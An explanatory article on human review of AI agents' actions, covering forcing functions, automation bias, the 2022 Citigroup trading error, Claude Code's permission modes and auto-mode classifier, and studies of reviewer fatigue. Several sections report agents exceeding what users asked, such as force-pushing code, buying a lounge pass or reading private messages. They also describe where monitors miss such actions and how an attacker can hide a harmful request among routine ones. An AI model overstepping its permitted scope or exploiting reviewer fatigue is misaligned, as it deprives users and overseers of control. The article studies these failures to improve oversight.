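# Designing the handoff of authority from AI agents to human reviewers

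## What a handoff is, and how a design can force a step

A handoff is the point at which an automated system stops and a person must decide or take control before it continues. An autopilot hands the aircraft back to its crew, trading software pauses for a dealer to confirm an order, and prescribing software makes a doctor recheck a dose. Handoffs now also occur with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools, such as running commands or editing files. When an agent reaches a step that its owners do not want it to take alone, it stops and passes the step to a human reviewer, who can approve, change or refuse it. Engineers call this point a gate if the work cannot continue until a stated condition is met, such as the reviewer's approval.

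A person who clicks "approve" without reading lets an AI agent's action proceed unreviewed. Designers have tried for decades to make it harder to skip checks like this, mostly in factories, cockpits, hospitals and trading rooms, and people who now build handoffs for AI agents take most of their methods from those fields.

### The six steps

Suppose a company uses an agent to remove duplicate customer entries from its database. The agent has found 1,200 apparent duplicates and written a command to delete them. Six steps follow: trigger, pause, presentation, decision, execution and record.

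The trigger is whatever makes the agent stop. It may be a rule, such as requiring approval for any command containing the word "delete", or the model's own estimate of how risky the command is. A rule that matches words misses a deletion inside a script with a harmless name. The model's estimate is least reliable where the model has misunderstood the task, which is where the company most needs a reviewer. Widening the trigger to catch everything creates more requests, and people give each one less attention as they pile up (approval fatigue).

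Next, the agent must actually pause. If it holds a second set of database credentials, or continues with later work that assumes the deletion, the action may already be partly under way when the reviewer decides. Someone must also choose a safe default in advance, meaning what the system does if the reviewer does not answer in time. For a deletion, the safe default is to leave the rows alone, but few cases are that easy.

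Presentation covers what the reviewer sees. The bare command shows which table it will touch, but not that some of the 1,200 "duplicates" are a father and son who share a name and address. If the agent also writes the summary, the summary will contain the same misunderstanding, and the reviewer will be checking the agent's work against the agent's own account.

The decision can be wrong because the reviewer misclicked, didn't understand how the company's customer records work, or wasn't the right person to answer the request. Errors in execution are harder to notice. An import might add records between the request and the approval, so that the same command now matches 9,000 rows. Or the agent might change the command slightly after it is approved. The usual fix is to tie the approval to the exact text of the command, the exact database and the expected number of rows, and to let it expire,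 so that any change sends the request back to the reviewer.

The record should show who approved what, when, and what was on the screen at the time. A log entry that reads "approved, 14:02" does not show whether the reviewer saw the matching names. A fuller log, with the time each reviewer took and the share of requests they refused, is also the easiest evidence a company can get on whether its reviewers examine requests before deciding.

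### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The remedy that will help depends on the kind of error the reviewer made. The standard classification, from the psychologist James Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorts errors by what happened to the person's intention. In a slip, the plan was sound but the action was wrong, as when a physician means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5. In a lapse, the person forgets something, as when a nurse forgets a dose and gives it late. In a mistake, the person acts as intended but the plan is wrong, as when a physician carefully applies the wrong formula to the dose of a patient with kidney disease.

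The reviewer of the database command can make all three kinds of error. She means to click "refuse" but hits "approve" (a slip). She intends to take a backup first, but the phone rings and she forgets (a lapse). Or she studies the list carefully but approves the command because she wrongly believes that a shared name and address always mean a single customer (a mistake). Reason (1995) argued in *Understanding adverse events* that these errors have different mechanisms and need different methods of risk management.

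A forcing function is a design that makes the next step impossible until the person has done the correct one. It suits slips and lapses because the right step is known in advance and the person already intends to take it. For example, the approve button can stay disabled until a fresh backup exists, so a reviewer distracted by a phone call can't approve without one. This doesn't work against the mistaken belief about names and addresses. To block the wrong approval, the system would have to know which customers are real duplicates, and then it wouldn't need the reviewer. A design can still require a mental step, such as giving one's own answer before seeing the AI's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. It ensures that the reviewer gives an answer, but not that the answer is good.

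This is less of a restriction than it sounds, since people forget steps very often. Reason splits an action into forming the plan, storing the intention, executing it and checking on progress. He says omission is the most frequent type of error because a step can be missed at any of these four stages. Dismukes (2007), who studied cockpit errors at NASA, describes five American airline accidents in which a crew's omission of a normal step played a central part. Two crews had not set the flaps and slats for take-off. Of the other three, one had left hydraulic pumps on the wrong setting, one had left the heating of an airspeed sensor off, and one had not armed the spoilers before landing.

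### Interlocks, lock-ins, lockouts and poka-yoke

The cognitive psychologist Donald Norman made the term "forcing function" familiar to designers through his book *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988). He distinguished three kinds, which Wan and Bolton later formalized in *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction*. An interlock forces operations into the proper order. For example, a driver must press the foot brake before the car will shift out of "park". The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course connects that design with the 1980s Audis that lurched off when drivers shifted out of park. A lock-in keeps an operation going so that nobody can end it too early. A word processor, for instance, will not close a changed document until the user chooses to save or discard the changes. A lockout keeps people away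 from a danger or blocks a particular error. Some stairwells have a gate at ground level that stops people fleeing a fire from running on down to the basement.

Manufacturing has the same idea under another name. The Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo called such devices poka-yoke, or "mistake-proofing". According to Lean Blog's *Poka-Yoke and Shigeo Shingo* (2024), he first said "foolproofing" but dropped the word after it made a worker cry. The publisher's description of his book, Routledge's *Zero Quality Control Source Inspection and the Poka-Yoke System*, counts 112 examples, most of which cost less than $100. Shingo distinguished control devices, which stop the process, from warning devices, which only alert the worker. A washing machine that will not start with its door open is a control device, while a car that chimes about an unfastened seat belt but still drives is a warning device.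 The corresponding terms in software are hard stop, which the user cannot dismiss, and soft warning, which the user can.

Wan and Bolton work out which kind of forcing function can prevent which error. Let *A* be the set of actions in the correct procedure and *B* the set in the erroneous one. If *B* contains an action that *A* lacks, a lockout on that action is enough, and they recommend it as the least restrictive choice. If every action in *B* also belongs to *A*, an interlock is necessary, because the two procedures differ only in the order and context of their actions.

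For a reviewer, the correct procedure is to open the list of rows, go through it and click "approve". The erroneous one is just to click "approve". Because that click is also part of the correct procedure, a lockout would have to disable the button and would stop every proper approval along with the careless ones. An interlock can keep the button grey until the reviewer has scrolled to the end of the list, but it can't detect whether they read it.

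Forcing functions also have drawbacks. Wan and Bolton rank them by how much room they leave for a person to improvise when something happens that the designers didn't foresee, and the strictest leave the least. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human variability, which engineers tend to treat as a liability, is an asset without which few of their solutions would work. A lecturer at the College of Wooster (2025), teaching Norman's chapter, cautions that a carelessly designed forcing function annoys its users into bypassing it. Still, safety specialists rate the method highly. ISMP Canada's *Rank Order of Error Reduction Strategies*, a list for hospitals, puts forcing functions and constraints first. Reminders, checklists and double checks come fourth, education sixth, and punishment last, with the remark "no value".

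### Watching a machine that is usually right

A checklist is a list of steps or conditions that a person confirms one by one. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* recommends checklists to guard against slips and omissions, which it says account for most errors in medicine. But a paper checklist doesn't force anyone to do the checks, because a person can tick a box without looking at what it stands for. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) describes the same weakness in process plants, where managers made control room operators log readings to keep them attentive. She notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

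Her paper remains the starting point for this subject. Its central irony is that the more advanced an automatic system becomes, the more crucial the human contribution may be. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks", chiefly watching the machine and stepping in when it fails. People are bad at this. From experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, Bainbridge concludes that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happens. She proposes an automatic alarm but points out that somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails.

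The operator's skill also fades without practice, so the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most operator training. The operator cannot check the machine in any strict sense, because the company installed it to decide better or faster than the operator. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong or other evidence contradicts it, weakens that judgement further. The bias comes partly from expectation, since Reason notes that in familiar tasks people accept a crude match to what they expect to see. It also comes partly from experience. Bainbridge wrote that operators will not monitor automatics well if the automatics have worked acceptably for a long time, and it is hard for the operators to see why they should.

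Practitioners have been quick to apply Bainbridge's paper to AI agents; the blog series *AI and the ironies of automation* applies it directly to office workers who oversee them. The comparison fits with one adjustment. A control-room operator watches continuously, while the reviewer in a handoff waits for a call. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to stay vigilant, but arrives without knowing what the agent has been doing. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas a reviewer answering a pop-up has a few seconds.

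She thought it a mistake to keep people alert by artificially raising the machine's failure rate, because they would stop trusting the machine. The same objection applies to planted errors, which are known faults that a manager inserts to test whether reviewers notice. She also advised that checks on human error should usually apply to the effects of an action rather than the sequence of steps, because a check on effects doesn't depend on how the person gets there. For the database, that means limiting how many rows any command may delete, however the command is written. Citigroup had such a limit in New York but not in Europe.

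### Citigroup's basket, 2 May 2022

In May 2024, two British regulators fined Citigroup's London broker-dealer for failings in its trading controls that went back years, and both focused on the events of a single morning. The desk's order system had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which a trader could. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave in markets, gives the sequence of events almost to the second.

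A trader meant to sell a $58 million basket of European shares as a hedge. A spreadsheet tool that traders could use to build such baskets was down, so the trader typed the order directly into the system. The system's form had separate fields for the monetary value and the number of index units, and the trader entered 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order became a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. In Reason's terms this was a slip, an error in carrying out a sound plan.

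The trader did check. The field the trader looked at multiplies the units by a reference price, but the data feed for that price was unavailable, and the system had substituted minus one. So the field displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total. This is close to a textbook case of automation bias, though the trader's expectation surely contributed as much as trust in the machine.

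At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that oversees the soundness of large firms, adds in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of them were hard blocks and 646 were soft. One soft block, a $100 million threshold on the whole basket, was meant to catch exactly this error. It fired, but its message could not give the basket's value because market data was missing. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose the override without scrolling down. A final confirmation box then correctly showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

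| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trader confirmed and sent on | 291 | $196 billion |
| Trading system refused on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to sell | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The figures are from the FCA, and its rounding leaves a small gap at the end. An algorithm was set to spread the sales over the day, which limited the damage. The trader noticed a strange position in a separate risk system and cancelled everything at 09:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of continental European stocks had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The firm lost $48 million.

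The monitoring staff did no better than Bainbridge would have predicted. One desk, covering for absent colleagues, did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. It was busy calling other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market had dropped. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, and that team emailed its warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

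The hard blocks stopped $248 billion that morning without anyone's attention, which no warning did. But they applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, so a $1.9 billion order in one stock could pass. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on the whole basket since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident. The FCA concluded that the same limit in Europe would have cancelled every order. Citigroup added it there eleven days after the accident and cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million.

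One accident can't show how often soft warnings work, because regulators have nothing to investigate when a trader reads the pop-up and cancels. This pop-up was poorly designed in any case. The Prudential Regulation Authority objected that traders could click through it "with ease", and the FCA objected that they could override it without scrolling. But forcing the trader to scroll would have meant some forty screens of warnings, and it is hard to believe that anyone would have read them. A single line with the total might have worked better, but the confirmation box already showed more or less that. The basket limit works without anyone reading it, but it catches only gross errors, and at $4 billion it would still have let through a basket fifty times the size the trader intended.

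## Approving an agent's commands one by one: Claude Code

Citigroup's trader clicked through one bad pop-up, but a programmer working with an AI agent may answer dozens of similar ones a day, and the right answer is nearly always yes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is the best-documented case because the company has published figures on how users answer and what they miss.

Claude Code usually runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The programmer describes a task, such as repairing a failing test, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished. Anthropic's manual on approvals, *Permission modes*, sets out how much the agent may do alone. In Manual mode, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The programmer sees the command and can allow it once, allow it and turn off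 future prompts for that kind of command, or refuse. Anthropic notes that the program around the model enforces these rules, so a model that has misread its instructions can't proceed without the required approval.

The weak step is how the prompt presents the command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is among the least informative formats in use. Even a short command can hide a lot. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a user who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever code the file contains. Prompts with too little information were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports the paper draws on.

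Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if that many deserved it.

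A more telling comparison in the August post is that users reject 39% of plans when Claude Code presents one for a whole task and waits for approval. So the same people do push back on some requests, and tools that force users to answer questions about a plan try to strengthen this habit. But rejecting a plan differs from rejecting a command. The option for rejecting a plan is "keep planning", with room to write what should change, so choosing it can simply continue the conversation. Programmers also know what they want from a task, but may have only a rough idea of what a chain of shell commands will do.

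### How users removed the prompts

Many users have turned off some or all of the approval requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and Anthropic says that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are narrow, covering one harmless test command. Others allow any shell command (5%) or any program run through an interpreter such as Python (another 43%), which is nearly as broad because a Python script can also delete files. It is unclear whether the two percentages refer to all users, in which case almost every rule-writer has in effect switched off the prompt for shell commands, or only to rule-writers, in which case about half have.

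A blunter method is the "bypass permissions" mode, in which Claude Code runs nearly everything without asking for approval. The manual advises using it only in isolated environments where the agent can't damage the host machine. A quarter of interactive sessions start in this mode, and about 62% of users have used it or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

Users approve commands automatically partly because the tools give them poor alternatives. *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a 2026 study of permission systems, found that commercial agents often offer only constant prompting or an automated reviewer over which the user has little control. In 80 of the 290 file reports, users had approved everything automatically, and the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. A long run of approvals also doesn't show that someone wants the agent to act alone. *Let the Agent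 Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, lists habit, fatigue and delivery pressure among the explanations for repeated approval. A tool that learned its rules from those approvals would make permanent rules out of choices users made when they were tired.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy shows the same drift over time. According to Blockchain News, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A person who approves each step has little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request, whereas a person who has turned the requests off can only watch and interrupt. That puts the programmer in the position of Bainbridge's control-room operator. They can stop an agent that spends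 ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but a deletion that takes under a second is over before they can interrupt it.

Experience may not account for the whole shift. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes a caveat from Anthropic that Claude Code asked about every action by default, so some of the shift may come from users setting it up as they would always have preferred. People who reach 750 sessions are also presumably those who liked the agent from the start.

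### One dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

Approval rates don't show which dangerous requests reviewers miss. Measuring that requires knowing which requests were dangerous, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described to them as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, which contained none of their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

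Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated check in "auto mode", which reviews an agent's actions in place of the user.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The remaining counts in the table follow from these figures.

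| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If commands had run only when both the check and the person let them through, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped. The check alone stopped 89.0%, so the person adds 0.6 percentage points.

Human reviewers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's. They probably caught fewer because some commands look harmless to any reviewer. A second reviewer helps much more when their mistakes differ from the first reviewer's.

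Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This large drop is approval fatigue, but it accounts for only about 12 percentage points. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so something other than fatigue caused most of the dangerous approvals.

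### How auto mode decides

Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview for Team customers, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the individual and Team plans, and the manual now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

Claude Code first checks each action against its permission rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule prompts the user for approval, and an "allow" rule lets the action run. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules, including those for Python. After checking the rules, it lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder, on the reasoning that programmers can inspect and undo such edits through version control. A second model, the classifier, checks nearly everything else before it runs.

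In the design Anthropic describes, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they couldn't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It left out the outputs because a web page or file may contain instructions from an attacker. A human reviewer who reads the agent's summary has no such protection. However, these omissions also deprive the classifier of context. If the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job ID or made it up.

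The classifier makes a fast yes-or-no pass that errs towards blocking, then a slower pass with written reasoning that rechecks whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast pass alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%. But the second pass also releases some actions it should not. On 52 real cases Anthropic had collected of agents going beyond what their users asked for, the classifier missed 6.6% with the fast pass alone and 17% with both.

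In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In Reason's terms these are mistakes, because the classifier correctly follows its procedure but starts from a false belief about what the user wanted.

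Anthropic distinguishes soft denials, which a user can lift with a specific request, from hard denials, which they can't. For example, a user can authorise a force-push by asking the agent to force-push a named branch, but not by asking it to clean up the repository. The built-in hard denial covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or type the command themselves. This is a lockout in Norman's sense, though it depends on a model recognising the forbidden action.

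After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer route. The programmer gets a notification and can permit a retry. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Users can't change either threshold. Auto mode resumes when the programmer approves the prompted action. According to the engineering post, Claude Code ends the process if an unattended run reaches either threshold. According to the current manual, it refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

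### What the last handoff is worth

In auto mode, commands that the classifier misses run without anyone seeing them, so the person is no longer a second check on them. The person sees a request from the agent after repeated blocks. The 0.6 points don't describe this handoff, because they apply when a person also reviews every command. The more relevant figure is the 85% of blocked commands (800 of 937) that testers approved. If every blocked command went to reviewers like these and their answer were final, the system would stop 137 of the 1,053 commands, six fewer than people caught without the check.

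That is the worst case, and the design mostly avoids it. A single block doesn't bring the prompt back. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 had a block of any kind, so three in a row should be much rarer. A programmer whose agent has just hit several blocks in a row also has a reason for suspicion that the testers lacked. But Anthropic's post gives no approval rate for these prompts, and the nearest evidence isn't encouraging.

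In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In another group, a model approved the routine actions and left ten for people to decide, including all seven that overreached. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so the model's filtering did not lead people to refuse more of them.

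Some of those approvals may have reflected what people wanted. Most people in both groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. It is harder to see why 19 of 44 people would let it read their private messages. The prompts used the same wording in both groups, so nothing in the description marked these actions as suspect. Prompts that included the classifier's objection might work better.

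The user knows things that the classifier doesn't. According to the manual, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure, for example that a storage bucket belongs to the company. A prompt could ask the user for that fact directly ("Is this bucket yours?"). Asking "Allow?" instead makes the user repeat a safety judgement at which the study's testers did far worse than the machine.

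Anthropic has kept people in charge of one class of action, commands that would delete the user's home folder or the root of the disk. When Claude Code recognises such a command, by default it skips the classifier and asks the user in the terminal, with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, it denies the command. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further deletions of this kind without asking until the user sends a new message. Denying unanswered requests is a safe default in the strict sense, and because the prompt appears so seldom, answering "no" will often be right.

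### Testing the evidence

The 13.6% figure deserves some suspicion because Anthropic paid for the study and published it in the post that announced the new default, along with a claim that Team and Enterprise customers who adopt auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. The vendor ran the sessions. Testers in someone else's environment had nothing to lose, which should make them less careful than programmers with their own files at stake. They also knew they were being evaluated, which should make them more careful. I would guess that the first effect is larger, but we can't tell from the study.

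The fall from 17% to 5% may also reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt, since those who click quickly get through more prompts and may have been more careless from the start.

The dangerous commands were also "clearly" dangerous, which suits a classifier built to spot force-pushes and mass deletions. The comparison is with the average person clicking through prompts, but for someone who reads every command, auto mode is "arguably a regression", according to the engineering post.

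Anthropic's second piece of evidence comes from real use. Its safety systems had flagged sessions in May and June 2026, and it had a model grade the harm in those from accounts that had agreed to share data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may differ in their work and their caution. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if auto mode changes which sessions get flagged, the gap could appear without any difference in harm.

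Outsiders have also tested the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions for Anthropic. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hostile content, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models themselves, and the test can't show much about what auto mode adds.

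The least favorable result comes from an independent stress test by researchers at HKUST in Hong Kong and ETH Zurich, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). It used 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that should have been stopped. The classifier reviewed 160 of the 253 actions. Among those, it missed 70.3% of the actions that should have been stopped and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and see no contradiction. They tested the version available in early April, before the changes that Anthropic described in August.

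Vague instructions are common in ordinary work, so the stress test is relevant to real use. However, it had no human reviewers for comparison. A programmer who knows which branches are old might do much better on such tasks than the classifier did, or might click "approve" as usual.

The software developer Simon Willison accepts the case against constant prompting. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the claims about hostile content. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. That advice is consistent with the study only if reviewers get few requests, expect them, and have something to lose.

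### Why people miss rare faults

Fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands, possibly in part because such commands are rare. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rarely there, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

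People who rarely find what they are looking for stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report finding it. Both adjustments make sense if the aim is to be right most of the time. If one command in a thousand is bad, a reviewer who approves them all is right 99.9% of the time.

The percentages won't carry over to command approval, because reading commands isn't visual search and the volunteers knew what they were looking for. But the pattern fits the two permission studies. Yan's participants, who blocked most of the overreach when they decided on every action, saw seven bad actions among 18, described in plain language. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many raw ones. Because the studies differed in both the share of bad actions and how the actions were presented, comparing them can't separate the two effects. Nobody has yet varied the share of bad commands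 while keeping everything else the same.

Airports have the same problem, since almost no passenger carries a bomb. They address it with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds or fails to, a message reveals that the threat was artificial. Supervisors get a detection rate for each screener, and screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would.

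Wolfe and colleagues later tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners in *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (2013). The screeners searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners learned after each bag whether they were right. The fifth went back to the low rate. The screeners detected a larger share of the threats in the fourth block than in the earlier ones, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

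A company might plant dangerous commands among an agent's requests to test its reviewers and keep them alert. If one request in a thousand is truly dangerous, planting one in every fifty raises the rate of faults to about 2%. The laboratory volunteers still missed 16% of faults at five times that rate, so planting this few would measure reviewers' vigilance well but probably improve it little. There is better evidence for a short session before the day's work, with many planted faults and immediate feedback.

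The safe way to plant a fault is to change only the text on the screen, as in Anthropic's study, so that approval does nothing. Each planted fault still takes some of the reviewer's attention. Bainbridge's worry about trust applies unless the software reveals each one immediately. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted faults, and their scores would then rise while they kept missing real ones.

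### How many requests to send

If attention runs out, a system that asks about everything may be less safe than one that asks about less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this argument into a model. A guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100, lets the action run if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a person. The person's reliability *r* depends on ℓ, the number of requests already reviewed:

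*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to request *C*, and each request after that lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th request and 20% from the 65th on.

Lowering the threshold then lets fewer dangerous actions run unseen but sends more of them to a tired reviewer. Turan ran the model on 125 actions chosen to be hard to judge, 83 of which needed approval or refusal.

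| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer is worse in each row, but the best policy still sends 80 or 90 of the 125, even when the reviewer starts to tire after ten. The guard is poor at telling which of these hard cases are dangerous, so it can't safely let many run without review. In the same model, an attacker can exploit fatigue by hiding a harmful request among many routine ones, and a guard that asks less often resists this attack for longer.

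Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed shape of the curve. The reviewer is simulated, and one author assigned the labels. Three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on which actions were risky (0.52, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also used a simulation with assumed fatigue, and found that the ranking of policies changed with the fatigue settings. Its more durable conclusion is that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the important ones remain.

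In Yan's study, fewer requests did not bring more careful answers. A third group wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, and approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on everything. The groups aren't strictly comparable, since the rule-writers saw only what their own rules sent them, and a session of about two minutes leaves little time for fatigue.

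Turan's model also needs adjusting for reviewers like Anthropic's testers, who caught about 17% when they were fresh, less than the 20% reliability Turan assigns to an exhausted reviewer. Sending such reviewers a request is not much different from approving it. Turan's guard can only ask or let the action run, while auto mode can also block the action and leave the agent to find another way, which takes none of the reviewer's attention. However, auto mode also hinders useful work by blocking some harmless actions. These made up 0.4% of actions in Anthropic's ordinary traffic and nearly a third of the acceptable actions in the stress test by Ji and colleagues.

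## Making reviewers answer questions before they accept an AI's plan

In Yan's study, sending people fewer requests did not make them more careful with each one. Another approach is to make reviewers answer a question before they can approve a plan. The woman reviewing the database clean-up might have to answer "What does this plan assume about two customers with the same name and address?" before approving the deletion. Unlike a greyed-out button, the question might make her notice that she is assuming they are the same person.

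Compulsory questions suit plans better than they suit single commands. A plan is a few steps in ordinary language, and Claude Code's users already reject 39% of the plans they see. The evidence that these questions improve reviewers' judgement is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests.

### From diagnosis to AI advice

The method comes from medicine. In 2003 the emergency physician Pat Croskerry published two papers on errors in diagnosis, one titled *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*. Doctors who misdiagnose often have the knowledge they need but put the information together badly. One remedy is to teach them about the biases that mislead them. Cognitive forcing instead acts at the moment of decision, by making the doctor go through a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out", or explicitly rule out an alternative.

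Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the method to AI advice. They start from dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions by fast rules of thumb and reason slowly only occasionally. Designers had hoped that an explanation beside each suggestion would help people catch an AI's errors, but checking an explanation takes effort, and people in the fast mode tend to treat its mere presence as a sign that the AI is competent. Buçinca and colleagues reasoned that an interface would have to interrupt this habit.

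One study tested the idea on 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour from a second list. A simulated AI advised them, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

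Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each swap would save and how close the flavours were. In one version of this plain design, the AI also displayed its confidence when it was unsure. The remaining participants worked with one of three forcing designs:

- *On demand* hid the suggestion until the person clicked to see it.
- *Update* made the person answer first, then showed the suggestion and allowed a change.
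- *Wait* displayed a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds, to give the person time to form a view.

| | No AI | Plain explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
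| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

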